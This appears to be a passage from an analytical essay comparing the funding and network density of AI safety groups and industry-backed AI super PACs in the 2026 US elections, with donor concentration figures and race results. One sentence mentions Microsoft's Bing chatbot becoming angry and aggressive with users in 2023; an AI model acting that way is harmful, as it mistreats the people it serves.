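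Accelerationism doesn't imply a position on federal override. A consistent accelerationist might oppose a national AI law as firmly as a state one, and R Street could want one national rule for ordinary free-market reasons. The boundary rule is based on what an organisation has requested from Congress, so someone with "e/acc" in their X profile stays off the map unless they also belong to a group that has made the request.

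Most of the people who post such things are probably unpaid. They resemble the bloggers on Weiss-Blatt's map of AI safety, who share a vocabulary with the big donors but don't necessarily get money from them. Krishnan told an audience in India that the European Union should be "less focused on doomerism", but his use of the word shows only that he reads the same people.

According to Hashim, Innovation Council Action regularly posts videos of Sacks, Huang and other sceptics of AI regulation, and the Midas Project, an advocacy group critical of AI companies, has compiled evidence that paid influencers spread some of them. If so, part of what looked to viewers like a popular movement was advertising. A contract, an invoice or a sponsor's name would show that someone was paid to spread a particular video, and the same evidence would show that a creator was paid to post warnings about extinction.

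People may already believe what they are paid to say, and their donors may believe it too. Andreessen, for example, wrote the manifesto almost two years before he gave Leading the Future its first $12.5 million.

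## Which network is denser or more concentrated on the available data?

Public records are not enough to calculate the density of either network as a whole. Nobody has published a list of both networks' members that uses the same criteria for each, or a record of the ties among those members. But the main election groups, Public First and Leading the Future, file the same forms with the same agency, so anyone can compare their donors and transfers.

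The two groups have similar structures. Leading the Future depends on fewer named donors, while most of Public First's election money comes from donors it doesn't name. In the table, "calculated" means worked out from published figures.

| Measure | AI safety | Industry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign spending by the main super PAC group | $23.3 million in 14 races | $37.3 million in 50 races | Published |
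| Share of that spending on one candidate | 56% | 22% | Published |
| Density, counting only the hub's transfers | 0.50 | 0.40 | Calculated |
| Density, counting all known transfers | 0.83 | 0.40 | Calculated |
| Density of the hub's recipients after projection | 1 | 1 | Calculated |
| Super PAC money from named donors | About 15% | Nearly 100% | Calculated |
| Sum of squared shares, named donors by household | 0.15 | 0.33 | Calculated |
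| Sum of squared shares, named donors by employer | 0.55 | 0.54 | Calculated |
| Sum of squared shares, all super PAC money | Anywhere from 0 to 0.72 | 0.33 | Calculated |
| Largest funder's share of grants to nonprofits | No reliable figure | No figure | Unavailable |
| Researchers' collaborations within their own field | 73.5% | No figure | Published for AI safety only |
| Density of the whole network | No figure | No figure | Unavailable |

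### Where Public First's money comes from

Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, founded Public First Action in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. The nonprofit has three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The third, Public First PAC, works with both parties.

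The investigative outlet Bellingcat used federal filings to trace transfers from Public First Action (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). The group had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC, a total of $24.3 million.

Anthropic had barred the use of its first $20 million, given in February 2026, for this spending, although Bloomberg, the Washington Post and Transformer had all written as if the gift would pay for election advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction, which Anthropic disclosed only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. When Anthropic announced another $20 million in July, it said that neither gift could be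 used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

The restriction probably matters less than it seems. Election work cannot be the primary activity of a 501(c)(4), which lawyers usually take to mean that it must stay below half of the group's spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million of other donors' money on elections and stay under half, which is well above its $24.3 million in transfers.

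Public education can also look like campaigning. One of the group's advertisements said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. According to Transformer, tax rules don't necessarily treat this as political activity, because the advertisement doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

Citation Needed describes the Public First network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, which is its largest publicly known donor. But Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised over $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If that figure is right, Anthropic's July gift would bring the total to at least $100 million, of which the company gave at most 40%, less than the other donors combined.

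Anthropic's staff also give directly to the super PACs, and the company's restriction doesn't cover those gifts. By the end of June they had given $3.15 million, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and $999,900 from a researcher, Peter Lofgren. Axios found gifts from Google and OpenAI employees in Public First PAC's second-quarter filing too. Counting employees' gifts as their employer's would make OpenAI a donor to both sides.

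The company also has a conventional political committee, AnthroPAC, which gives directly to candidates of both parties. Employees may each contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Two hundred employees would have to give the maximum to match Amodei's one gift to the super PAC.

### What the two groups spent

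AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to the tracker figures Stan reports. The tracker's pages for the two main groups show $37.3 million for Leading the Future and $23.3 million for Public First, which leaves about $18 million unexplained.

The gap between the two groups may be smaller than the table shows, because Public First's page may not yet include all of its spending. Sledge put the two groups' combined spending on primaries at $50.7 million. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, so about $27 million of its total went to primaries. That leaves roughly $23 million of primary spending for Public First, which is its whole total on the tracker, so either it spent almost nothing on the general election or the tracker is behind.

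Public First concentrated its spending more than Leading the Future did. It spent $13.2 million, or 56% of its recorded total, supporting Alex Bores, while Leading the Future spent 22% of its total opposing him. A map that linked any two committees that spent on the same candidate would link Think Big to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent on opposite sides, so it needs to record whether each committee supported or opposed the candidate.

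### The same shape at two sizes

Koltai found that Leading the Future gave $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission. Half of that total went out in the second quarter of 2026, which explains how the two arms could spend more than the $20 million in transfers recorded up to March. Leading the Future also sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee for state elections, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Build American AI received money too, but the amount is not public.

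So each group has a hub that hands out money. Public First Action has three recipients and Leading the Future has four. Counting only the hubs' transfers gives

density of Public First = 3 / 6 = 0.50

density of Leading the Future = 4 / 10 = 0.40.

The densities differ only because of the one extra recipient, since a hub-and-spoke network becomes less dense as it grows. Both networks have a centralization of 1, the maximum. Adding Building the Future, the committee that reported no donations before the election, would lower the second figure to 4/15, or 0.27. If Leading the Future turns out to have funded it, the figure would be 5/15, or 0.33.

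Public First also moves money between its super PACs. Public First PAC sent $4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values. These transfers link two more pairs, so five of the six possible ties exist and density rises to 0.83. Centralization drops to 0.33 because Public First PAC now has as many ties as Public First Action. On a chart, the AI safety group would look twice as dense as its rival and much less dependent on one node.

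This mostly reflects how each group collects its money. Public First PAC collects gifts from people who are willing to be named and passes them on. In the second quarter it raised about $3.4 million, much of it from Anthropic's staff, and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios. Leading the Future's big donors give directly to its hub, so it doesn't need another committee to collect donations. If committees under common control count as one organisation, each group is a single node and density is undefined for both.

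The figure also depends heavily on which groups are included. Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC backed by technology workers, wants strong AI safety rules too, and had nearly $400,000 in July. If it has no ties to Public First's organisations, adding it to the map gives five ties out of ten possible ones, and the density falls from 0.83 to 0.50.

Projection removes even these differences. Public First Action's three recipients share a donor, which links all three pairs, and Leading the Future's four recipients share a donor, which links all six. The density is therefore 1 on both sides, and either camp could publish its opponent's projected network as proof that the opponent is a single, tightly knit group.

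### How few donors?

Outside donors gave Leading the Future's committees about $75.9 million, and three households gave $25 million each. The sum of squared shares is therefore

3 × (25 / 75.9)² ≈ 0.33,

with almost nothing added by the smaller gifts. If Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz count as one donor because they run the same firm, the result is

(50 / 75.9)² + (25 / 75.9)² ≈ 0.54.

Treating Greg and Anna Brockman as two donors instead, and everyone else separately, gives 0.27.

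These results depend on the total. Koltai puts it at $125 million, citing federal filings, but Citation Needed and Transformer's tracker use the same filings and both show about $75 million from the hub's donors. The lower figure fits the rest of the accounts. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November, and it ended the elections with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan. Together, those sums are close to $75 million and about $50 million short of Koltai's total.

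Public First's named donors gave about $4.3 million by the end of June, according to the gifts listed in Citation Needed. The three largest donors supplied 58% of that money, while three households supplied 99% of Leading the Future's. The sum of squared donor shares, a measure of concentration, is about 0.15 for Public First and 0.33 for Leading the Future.

Grouping the donors by employer removes that difference. Anthropic's staff gave 73% of the named money, which brings the sum of squares to 0.55, compared with 0.54 for Leading the Future. The two sides therefore differ clearly when the same rule is applied to people, but not when it is applied to companies.

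Counting by household seems fairer for the researchers. Andreessen and Horowitz founded their firm and speak for it, whereas someone like Lofgren has no such control over Anthropic and may have formed their views about AI before taking the job. Amodei is the exception. But the employer is still relevant, because the staff's ability to give half a million dollars at a time presumably depends largely on the value of Anthropic's shares.

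A bigger problem is that the named gifts make up only about 15% of the $28.6 million that Public First's super PACs have taken in from outside. The other $24.3 million came from Public First Action. The sum of squares for the total could be as high as 0.72 if one person gave that $24.3 million, or close to 0 if thousands did. Leading the Future's figure falls within that range however its donors are grouped, so nobody outside Public First can tell which group's election money comes from fewer people.

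### Which side hides more?

Transformer raised this problem in the spring, when at least $5.5 million in undisclosed money had reached Public First's super PACs. Later transfers bring the total to $24.3 million. The 85% share is approximate because the list of named donors stops in June. Later gifts from named donors would lower it, but the named total would have to nearly double to bring the undisclosed share down to 75%.

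According to Transformer, Public First Action was the only AI group then sending money from a 501(c)(4) to super PACs. Leading the Future's super PACs named all their donors. This criticism comes from Public First's side of the dispute, which makes it more credible. Public First Action, which lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

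He is right that undisclosed funding is common in Washington. It still weakens Public First's position, because voters could find out that Andreessen and the Brockmans had paid for Leading the Future's advertisements but usually could not find out who had paid for Public First's.

Leading the Future is less open about other parts of its funding and spending. Transformer judges that Build American AI almost certainly has undisclosed donors of its own. Perplex AI, which gave $100,000, is legally separate from Perplexity, a government contractor that is barred from spending money on elections. More than $30 million of Leading the Future's spending went through the Delaware companies. Leading the Future therefore hides where its money goes, while Public First mostly hides its donors, although nobody seems to have checked Public First's vendors in the same way.

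The two sides' unexplained sums are close when the nonprofits are included. About $56 million of Public First Action's $80 million in June is from unknown donors, after subtracting Anthropic's first $20 million and the $4.3 million in named gifts to its super PACs. Leading the Future has announced at least $64 million more than its federal filings show. But Public First Action says it has received its money, while some of Leading the Future's may be pledges that donors will never pay.

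### Coefficient Giving's share

Election spending is a small and recent part of what AI safety donors fund. The accusations against them are mostly about grants for research, fellowships and policy work. Coefficient Giving is the largest donor in that area, but it doesn't say what share of the money it provides.

Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, had made $330 million in grants to the field by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. That same year, Nirit Weiss-Blatt put effective altruist funding for work on existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars. From these figures, Open Philanthropy's share of the field's early funding was roughly two thirds. That estimate is probably too high, because Weiss-Blatt's total leaves out donors with no connection to effective altruism.

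The share also depends on what counts as AI safety. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $97 million from the same foundation and studies many subjects, such as semiconductors and the Chinese technology industry. Including or excluding a grantee of that size would change the share by several percentage points.

The size of the field in more recent years is known only roughly. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy in 2023, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about twenty times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. If Coefficient supplied a third of it, its grants that year came to $150 million to $250 million, and if it supplied three fifths, $270 million to $450 million. Adding up its published grants for 2024, with a stated rule for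 which ones concern AI safety, would narrow the range for Coefficient, but the total for everyone else would still be a guess.

The sum of squared shares is at least the square of the largest donor's share, so it is at least 0.11 if that share is one third and at least 0.36 if it is three fifths. Coefficient's share would have to be about 57% to produce Leading the Future's 0.33 on its own.

Even then the two numbers would measure different things. A grant may pay for years of university research, while a gift to a super PAC pays for a few weeks of television ads. The industry's equivalent of Coefficient's grants is the money that companies and investors give to think tanks, trade associations and academics, and most of that money is secret. AI companies also pay for their own safety research, which Coefficient's estimate excludes because it isn't philanthropy.

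Coefficient's request for more donors supports the critics' claim that the field depends on it. Coefficient gives several reasons for the request. Its main partner, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, declines to fund some promising groups and may be a poor fit for conservative ones. Policy groups also need donors who suit their politics, so a right-leaning group does better with donors known to be on the right. Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source, and Coefficient has sometimes offered to match what they raise elsewhere.

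An organisation that wanted to control the field would have little reason to do this. But Coefficient Giving also offers to choose the grants, and it already advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. A map would show each donor as a separate node, so measured funder concentration would fall as they gave more, even if they all followed the same adviser's recommendations. Donors Trust created the opposite problem in the climate research by making many donors appear as one. A careful map would record advice as a separate kind of tie, though few donors publish whose advice they take.

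Campos and Schiff think it is hard to overstate how much this funding shaped the field, and they cite critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture". But they describe people who share a funder and disagree about basic strategy. Some blame Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI for speeding up the technology they fear, while others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. They also disagree about whether Anthropic has done more good than harm.

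### Who writes papers with whom

The best measurements of ties in AI safety come from research papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared AI safety with AI ethics, the study of present harms such as bias and discrimination. They used keyword searches and a language model to select 6,442 of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were on safety only, 2,959 on ethics only and 609 on both. They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper.

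One study found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. For ethics researchers, the figure was 68.2%.

These percentages need a baseline, because two groups of similar size would have many internal ties by chance. We can calculate one from the three figures. For every tie between the fields, there must be about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. Each tie has two ends, and safety researchers hold about 55% of them. If the ends were joined at random, 51% of ties would fall within a field. The separate figures would be 38% for safety and 29% for ethics.

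Both fields are therefore far more inward-looking than chance would make them. Safety looks five points more inward-looking than AI ethics, but chance alone would produce a nine-point gap because safety researchers have more ties. Relative to chance, AI ethics is at least as insular. This is awkward for the critics from that field who told Politico in 2023 that the effective altruists were unusually coordinated, although writing papers together is different from lobbying together.

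The method pushes the percentages up because Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the papers they had written, so two people who write together tend to get the same label. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject, but this can't be quite right, because someone who has written only safety papers cannot share a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers. The two groups must include some of the 2,328 authors, just over half of the network, who had published on both subjects.

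They also found that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With the field labels shuffled at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore comes from the co-authorship network as a whole, where a few prolific people connect everyone, and only about five percentage points reflect the division between safety and ethics. The division is clearer in how easily people can reach one another, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

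None of this compares AI safety with its opponents in industry. Accelerationists don't have their own research field, and many people who build AI for the companies on that side also publish on safety. A better comparison group might be researchers who work on making AI more capable, drawn from the same conferences and with ties counted by the same rule.

### Counting the organisations

Calculating the density of the whole AI safety network would require a full list of its members, and two counts come close. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 49 organisations that work on policy and other non-technical parts of AI safety, which together have the equivalent of 500 full-time staff. In spring 2026, MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, commissioned a larger census that also covers technical groups and estimates each organisation's staff and annual spending, mostly from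 public information.

Forty-nine organisations have 1,176 possible ties. If Coefficient funded 20 of them and nobody else funded more than one, projection would produce 190 ties and a density of 0.16. If Coefficient funded 40, projection would produce 780 ties and a density of 0.66. The most useful missing fact is therefore how many of the 49 it funds, and its grant list could supply most of the answer.

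A census of staff and budgets has some of the same problems as a count of ties, though it doesn't record ties. Some funders hold leadership or advisory posts at several of the groups they pay for, so one person can appear on several staff lists. Some organisations pass on grants for others, so adding up budgets counts the same money twice. Others train young researchers in many subjects and devote perhaps a fifth of their effort to AI.

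The two counts aren't independent, either. MATS supplied data for the 2025 list before commissioning its own census, and Coefficient Giving funds MATS. Agreement between the counts would therefore be weaker evidence than it seems, as it was when climate researchers kept building on one another's lists. Nobody seems to have tried to count the industry side by a stated rule, and the closest thing to a roster is still the 43 names on the January letter.

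## If both sides are dense, what is left of the charge?

If someone compiled both rosters by the same rule and found the two networks equally dense, AI safety would no longer look unusual. The objection to how closely its groups are linked depends on other political causes being more loosely linked, but the AI industry's network, the nearest comparison, would be just as closely linked.

Equal density would leave the rest of the charge unanswered. Two companies that both fix prices look ordinary beside each other, but their customers still overpay. Equal density also wouldn't show that METR is independent, that Andreessen Horowitz's preferred laws would benefit the public, or that either side is right about how dangerous AI is.

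They would, however, make density poor evidence of wrongdoing on either side. Suppose 90% of the networks that serve their funders' private interests are dense, but so are 80% of those that don't, because a few large donors can make almost any cause look dense. Someone who gave even odds that a network served its funders, then learned that it was dense, should raise the probability only from 0.50 to

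0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The percentages are invented, but whenever the two are close, density hardly distinguishes bad networks from good ones. Critics then have to examine particular ties and what people do with them.

The argument from symmetry is easy to misuse, too. Pointing out that Sriram Krishnan used to work for Andreessen Horowitz does not answer a critic who asks who paid a Senate aide's salary. So far, its premise also holds only for the two main groups of election committees, whose densities are similar if one counts only the transfers from each hub.

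### What each side says is different

Critics of AI safety emphasize its shared beliefs. A grantmaker that funds people whose reasoning it finds sound will end up with grantees who agree with it, without giving any orders. Defenders reply that the people in any cause, including accelerationism, agree about something, and that AI safety groups with the same funder still disagree over strategy. Grant records could partly test whether funders select for agreement. If groups that want binding limits on Anthropic raise much less from its employees than similar groups that don't, those donors are selecting for agreement, whether or not they intend to.

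The funding of evaluators is a more serious worry, because governments and the public may rely on outside evaluators to say when a model is dangerous. A drug company's money would compromise an institute that tests its drugs even if the drugs worked and the scientists were honest, since the institute might hesitate to publish bad news. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which addresses the most direct conflict of interest but not funding from foundations that hold AI shares. Readers would have to check an evaluator's reports, not just a map of its funders, to see whether it goes easier on companies in which its donors own shares.

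The complaint about congressional fellowships is mostly about disclosure, since Horizon's director would not say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Defenders reply that other organisations place fellows too. A map would help here, because a researcher could count the offices that have a Horizon fellow and the offices that employ someone from an AI company or its investors. The count wouldn't show what any of these people wrote into a bill.

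Anthropic may also gain from its political spending. In a report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026), Molly White of Citation Needed said that the fight between the super PACs "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". She could be right, and Anthropic could also have given money for the reason it stated, that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily.

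Whether Anthropic would gain depends on the rule. If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on compliance, Anthropic could easily afford it, but a start-up might close. If the rule applied only above a computing threshold, as the FRONTIER Act does, the start-up would be exempt and the cost would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Settling this would require an estimate of what a given law would cost each company, which a count of ties can't provide.

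Critics of the industry start with profit. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans have money in companies that the rules would bind and are not obliged to give away the returns, whereas Moskovitz has said that his gains from Anthropic will go to philanthropy. This separates Moskovitz from the investors better than it separates the two networks, because Anthropic is a business and its staff hold shares in it. Investors reply that light rules keep America ahead of China. They may be right even though they would profit, since the financial interest that ownership records can establish has no bearing on the argument.

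Which side has more resources depends on the measure. Axios wrote in July that safety groups were "far behind industry fundraising". Three weeks earlier, Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, had used Transformer's figures to put spending by safety super PACs at nearly $28 million, against $22 million for the groups that want lighter rules. The industry had more money in the bank, but the safety side had spent a larger share of its funds. Leading the Future's committees later overtook Public First's in spending. Public filings can test the claim about resources better than they can test the other claims, at least for elections and lobbying.

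The last complaint is that the industry passes off paid campaigns as popular ones. Build American AI's alleged payments to influencers are the main example, but election ads raise a similar problem. The Texas Tribune describes an ad from Leading the Future's Republican arm that called Texas candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. According to Fortune (2026), ads by AI and crypto groups in the Illinois primaries only occasionally alluded to the industries paying for them.

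Campaigns have always talked about whatever moves voters, so an advertisement about something other than AI isn't deceptive in itself. Public First also keeps most of its donors' names from the voters who see its advertisements. Invoices and contracts could show who paid whom to say what. A researcher could also count how many of each network's advertisements mention AI, which nobody seems to have done.

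### Is the climate comparison fair?

Brulle and Farrell could start from the established scientific finding that people are warming the planet. A think tank that denied this was wrong, whoever funded it. It therefore made sense to ask why organisations kept repeating a false claim, and funding was an obvious possible explanation.

Most of the AI dispute has no such finding behind it. The claim that advanced AI will escape human control is a forecast, and how much growth a country should give up for a smaller chance of catastrophe is a question of values. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of such a risk is meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. They also quote Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who would wait for research on how much risk AI adds to that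 of existing computer systems. Neither position resembles denying a measured rise in temperature.

Casper and colleagues think the comparison holds anyway. They print three unlabelled passages that call for more evidence before anyone acts, and ask readers to guess the subjects. One comes from a cancer doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticised a California AI bill. The passages do sound alike. But a call for more evidence is a bad argument only if enough evidence already exists, and readers can't tell that from the wording. Farrell's method of comparing vocabulary would have the same limitation.

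Their better argument is that companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became angry and aggressive with users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If a government waits for proof before it acts, proof of the worst harms may therefore take the longest to arrive.

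They conclude that the first rules should help people find and study the risks. Someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone could accept that. But the argument doesn't establish how strict any further rules should be, since it would apply to almost any new technology that people fear.

Both disputes also mix fact and forecast. Much of the fight over cap and trade was about its future cost, and people can already check some claims about AI, including the assumptions behind CCIA's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion. The climate comparison works better for single claims like CCIA's than for whole networks.

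It is also hard to say which AI camp is the counter-movement. If the campaign for safeguards is the social movement, its industry opponents are the counter-movement, and some of the history fits. Effective accelerationism began as a joke about effective altruism. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic hadn't pushed for AI laws. But Public First was started months after Leading the Future to counter it.

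Andreessen's manifesto reverses the roles by treating technological progress as the cause and people who preach precaution as obstacles, which makes AI safety the counter-movement. Kayser-Bril instead describes talk of extinction as the industry's own delaying tactic. Which side a writer calls the counter-movement depends on which change the writer thinks ought to happen. The count of grants and directors is the same under all three accounts, so the climate researchers' methods can be applied to AI more safely than their moral conclusions can.

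### Does a dense network get its way?

Density measures ties inside a network, but a group that wants to change a law needs a route to someone outside it. If ten groups all work with one another but know nobody in Congress, their network has a density of 1 and no access. If the same groups had never met, but each had a friend on a different committee's staff, the density would be 0 and they would have ten contacts in Congress. Farrell's climate data are consistent with this, since an organisation's centrality did not predict how closely the press echoed its language.

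Coordination doesn't require density either. One funder can give the same instruction to twenty grantees that have never met, even though the density of that network is only 0.10. Twenty organisations whose directors all know each other may still agree on nothing. Joint action is better evidence of coordination. Duong (2026) calls Fairshake and Leading the Future "intertwined", partly because both have taken money from Andreessen Horowitz and its executives and both have spent on a few of the same races. But two groups that like to back probable winners will sometimes pick the same candidates without coordinating.

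The 2026 elections are a rougher test of influence. They show what happened when both networks spent heavily in public, though not what the networks' ties achieved.

### The Bores race

On June 23, 2026, Alex Bores lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly. Leading the Future and Public First had together spent $21.3 million on Bores, more than two fifths of their primary spending. Rogelberg's total is $27 million because it includes all the safety super PACs, which by that count spent $19 million supporting Bores.

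The winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, the AI safety bill that had made Bores a target. He also supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues from either.

After Bores lost, Josh Vlasto, a co-founder of Leading the Future, said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which favours regulation, took this restraint as an admission that the group had not caused the defeat. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Bores told Sledge that the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI".

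Kovacevich was less kind to Public First. It had wanted to say that it elected a champion of AI regulation, he told Rogelberg, and it could not. (Chamber of Progress opposes many state AI bills, so he is not a neutral judge.)

Calvin's story about the backlash is plausible, but the race can't confirm it. The attacks on Bores came alongside $19 million of outside support for him, and little-known candidates who start in single digits often rise once the campaign gets going. Lasher, who won, was the favourite, and the outside money on the two sides was roughly equal. He had $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, which together with the $8 million spent against Bores comes to about $18 million.

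In Utah, an attack on a supporter of regulation failed. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He campaigned against AI super PACs and won his race for the state Senate the same week Bores lost.

### November

Four days before the general election, The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) put the two networks' spending on it at $8.5 million, compared with $50.7 million on the primaries. Sledge found that 5% of direct spending went to contested general-election races, which would be about $3 million for these two networks.

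Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centers with helping them in key races and says that the groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn money into victories. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was not working. Altman had reason to say so, because OpenAI's employees had objected to Brockman's donations.

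The most quoted figures combine AI and crypto spending. By the morning after the election, news organisations had called twelve competitive races in which super PACs from either industry had spent money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that those super PACs spent $74.7 million backing the losing side in nine of them. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on one Senate race in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won back a seat. AI groups spent only about $7 million of the $74.7 million.

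The table lists the AI money in those races, from White's account.

| Race | Who spent | Amount | Position | Did that side win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1 million | For Darline Graham (R) | No |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $1 million | For Mike Rogers (R) | No |
| Colorado 8th | You Can Push Back | $977,000 | For Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Yes |
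| Alabama 2nd | Public First | $960,000 | For Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | For Susan Collins (R) | No |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 | Against Laurie Buckhout (R) | Yes |
| Colorado 8th | Public First | $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans (R) | Yes |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000 | For Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | No |
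| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 | For Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Yes |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 | For Ashley Hinson (R) | No |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future and perhaps others | $81,000 | For Roger Marshall (R) | No |

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. The groups backed eight Republicans, and seven lost. Public First's one loss came when it supported a Republican, and one of its two wins came when it opposed one. A group that had backed Democrats at random would have done well that night. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that other rich donors also did badly. Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

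AI may still have mattered in some places. In South Carolina the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. Voters across the country also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But those measures dealt only with data centers, while voters in a Senate race weigh many issues. In a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. So the November results support Public First's claim that voters dislike what the industry is building, but offer much less support for the idea that voters chose a Congress in order to regulate it.

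### Why wins and losses don't measure influence

Any group can improve its record by spending a little on candidates who are certain to win. A spokesman for Fairshake said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the safe races from the others and found that the crypto group won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Taken together, that makes

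(74 + 10) / (74 + 18) ≈ 0.91,

although its rate where the outcome was in doubt was only 10/18, or 0.56. Another twenty safe races would have raised the total to 93% without persuading a single voter. And about half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

The AI groups' records have the same flaw. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website counts 25 primary wins and one loss for the candidates Leading the Future had backed by the summer, with two still to face voters. Public First Action had won ten of eleven races, but it spent more than half of its money on Bores, its only loss, so whether it looks successful depends on whether one counts races or dollars.

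Citation Needed marks a group's goal as achieved if the candidate it supported won or the one it opposed lost. By that rule, Leading the Future succeeded in New York and Public First failed, though the seat went to a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future's larger aim was a single national framework, which was still being negotiated in November.

A better measure would ask what would have happened without the money. For votes in Congress, that comes to roughly

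effect of the spending = (change in a candidate's chance of winning × how differently the rival would vote) + changes in other politicians' behaviour.

In a safe seat the money barely changes the candidate's chance of winning, so the product in brackets is close to zero. In New York the product is small because the candidates were so alike. If the attacks cut Bores's chance of winning from 50% to 30%, and he and Lasher would differ on one AI vote in ten, the product is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The $8 million would then change, on average, one AI vote in fifty.

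If the spending had much effect, then, it was probably on politicians who weren't in the race. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future's message was that anyone who regulates AI without the industry's input becomes a target. Public First's was that those politicians can count on support. The filings wouldn't show that a legislator quietly dropped a bill after hearing about the $8 million, or sponsored one because Public First had promised to help.

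The fear created by a candidate's defeat can also fade. Brown's defeat in 2024 helped make Fairshake's reputation, and White argues that Brown's return gives lawmakers less reason to worry about Fairshake. Bores's defeat should have frightened fewer people to begin with, given who beat him.

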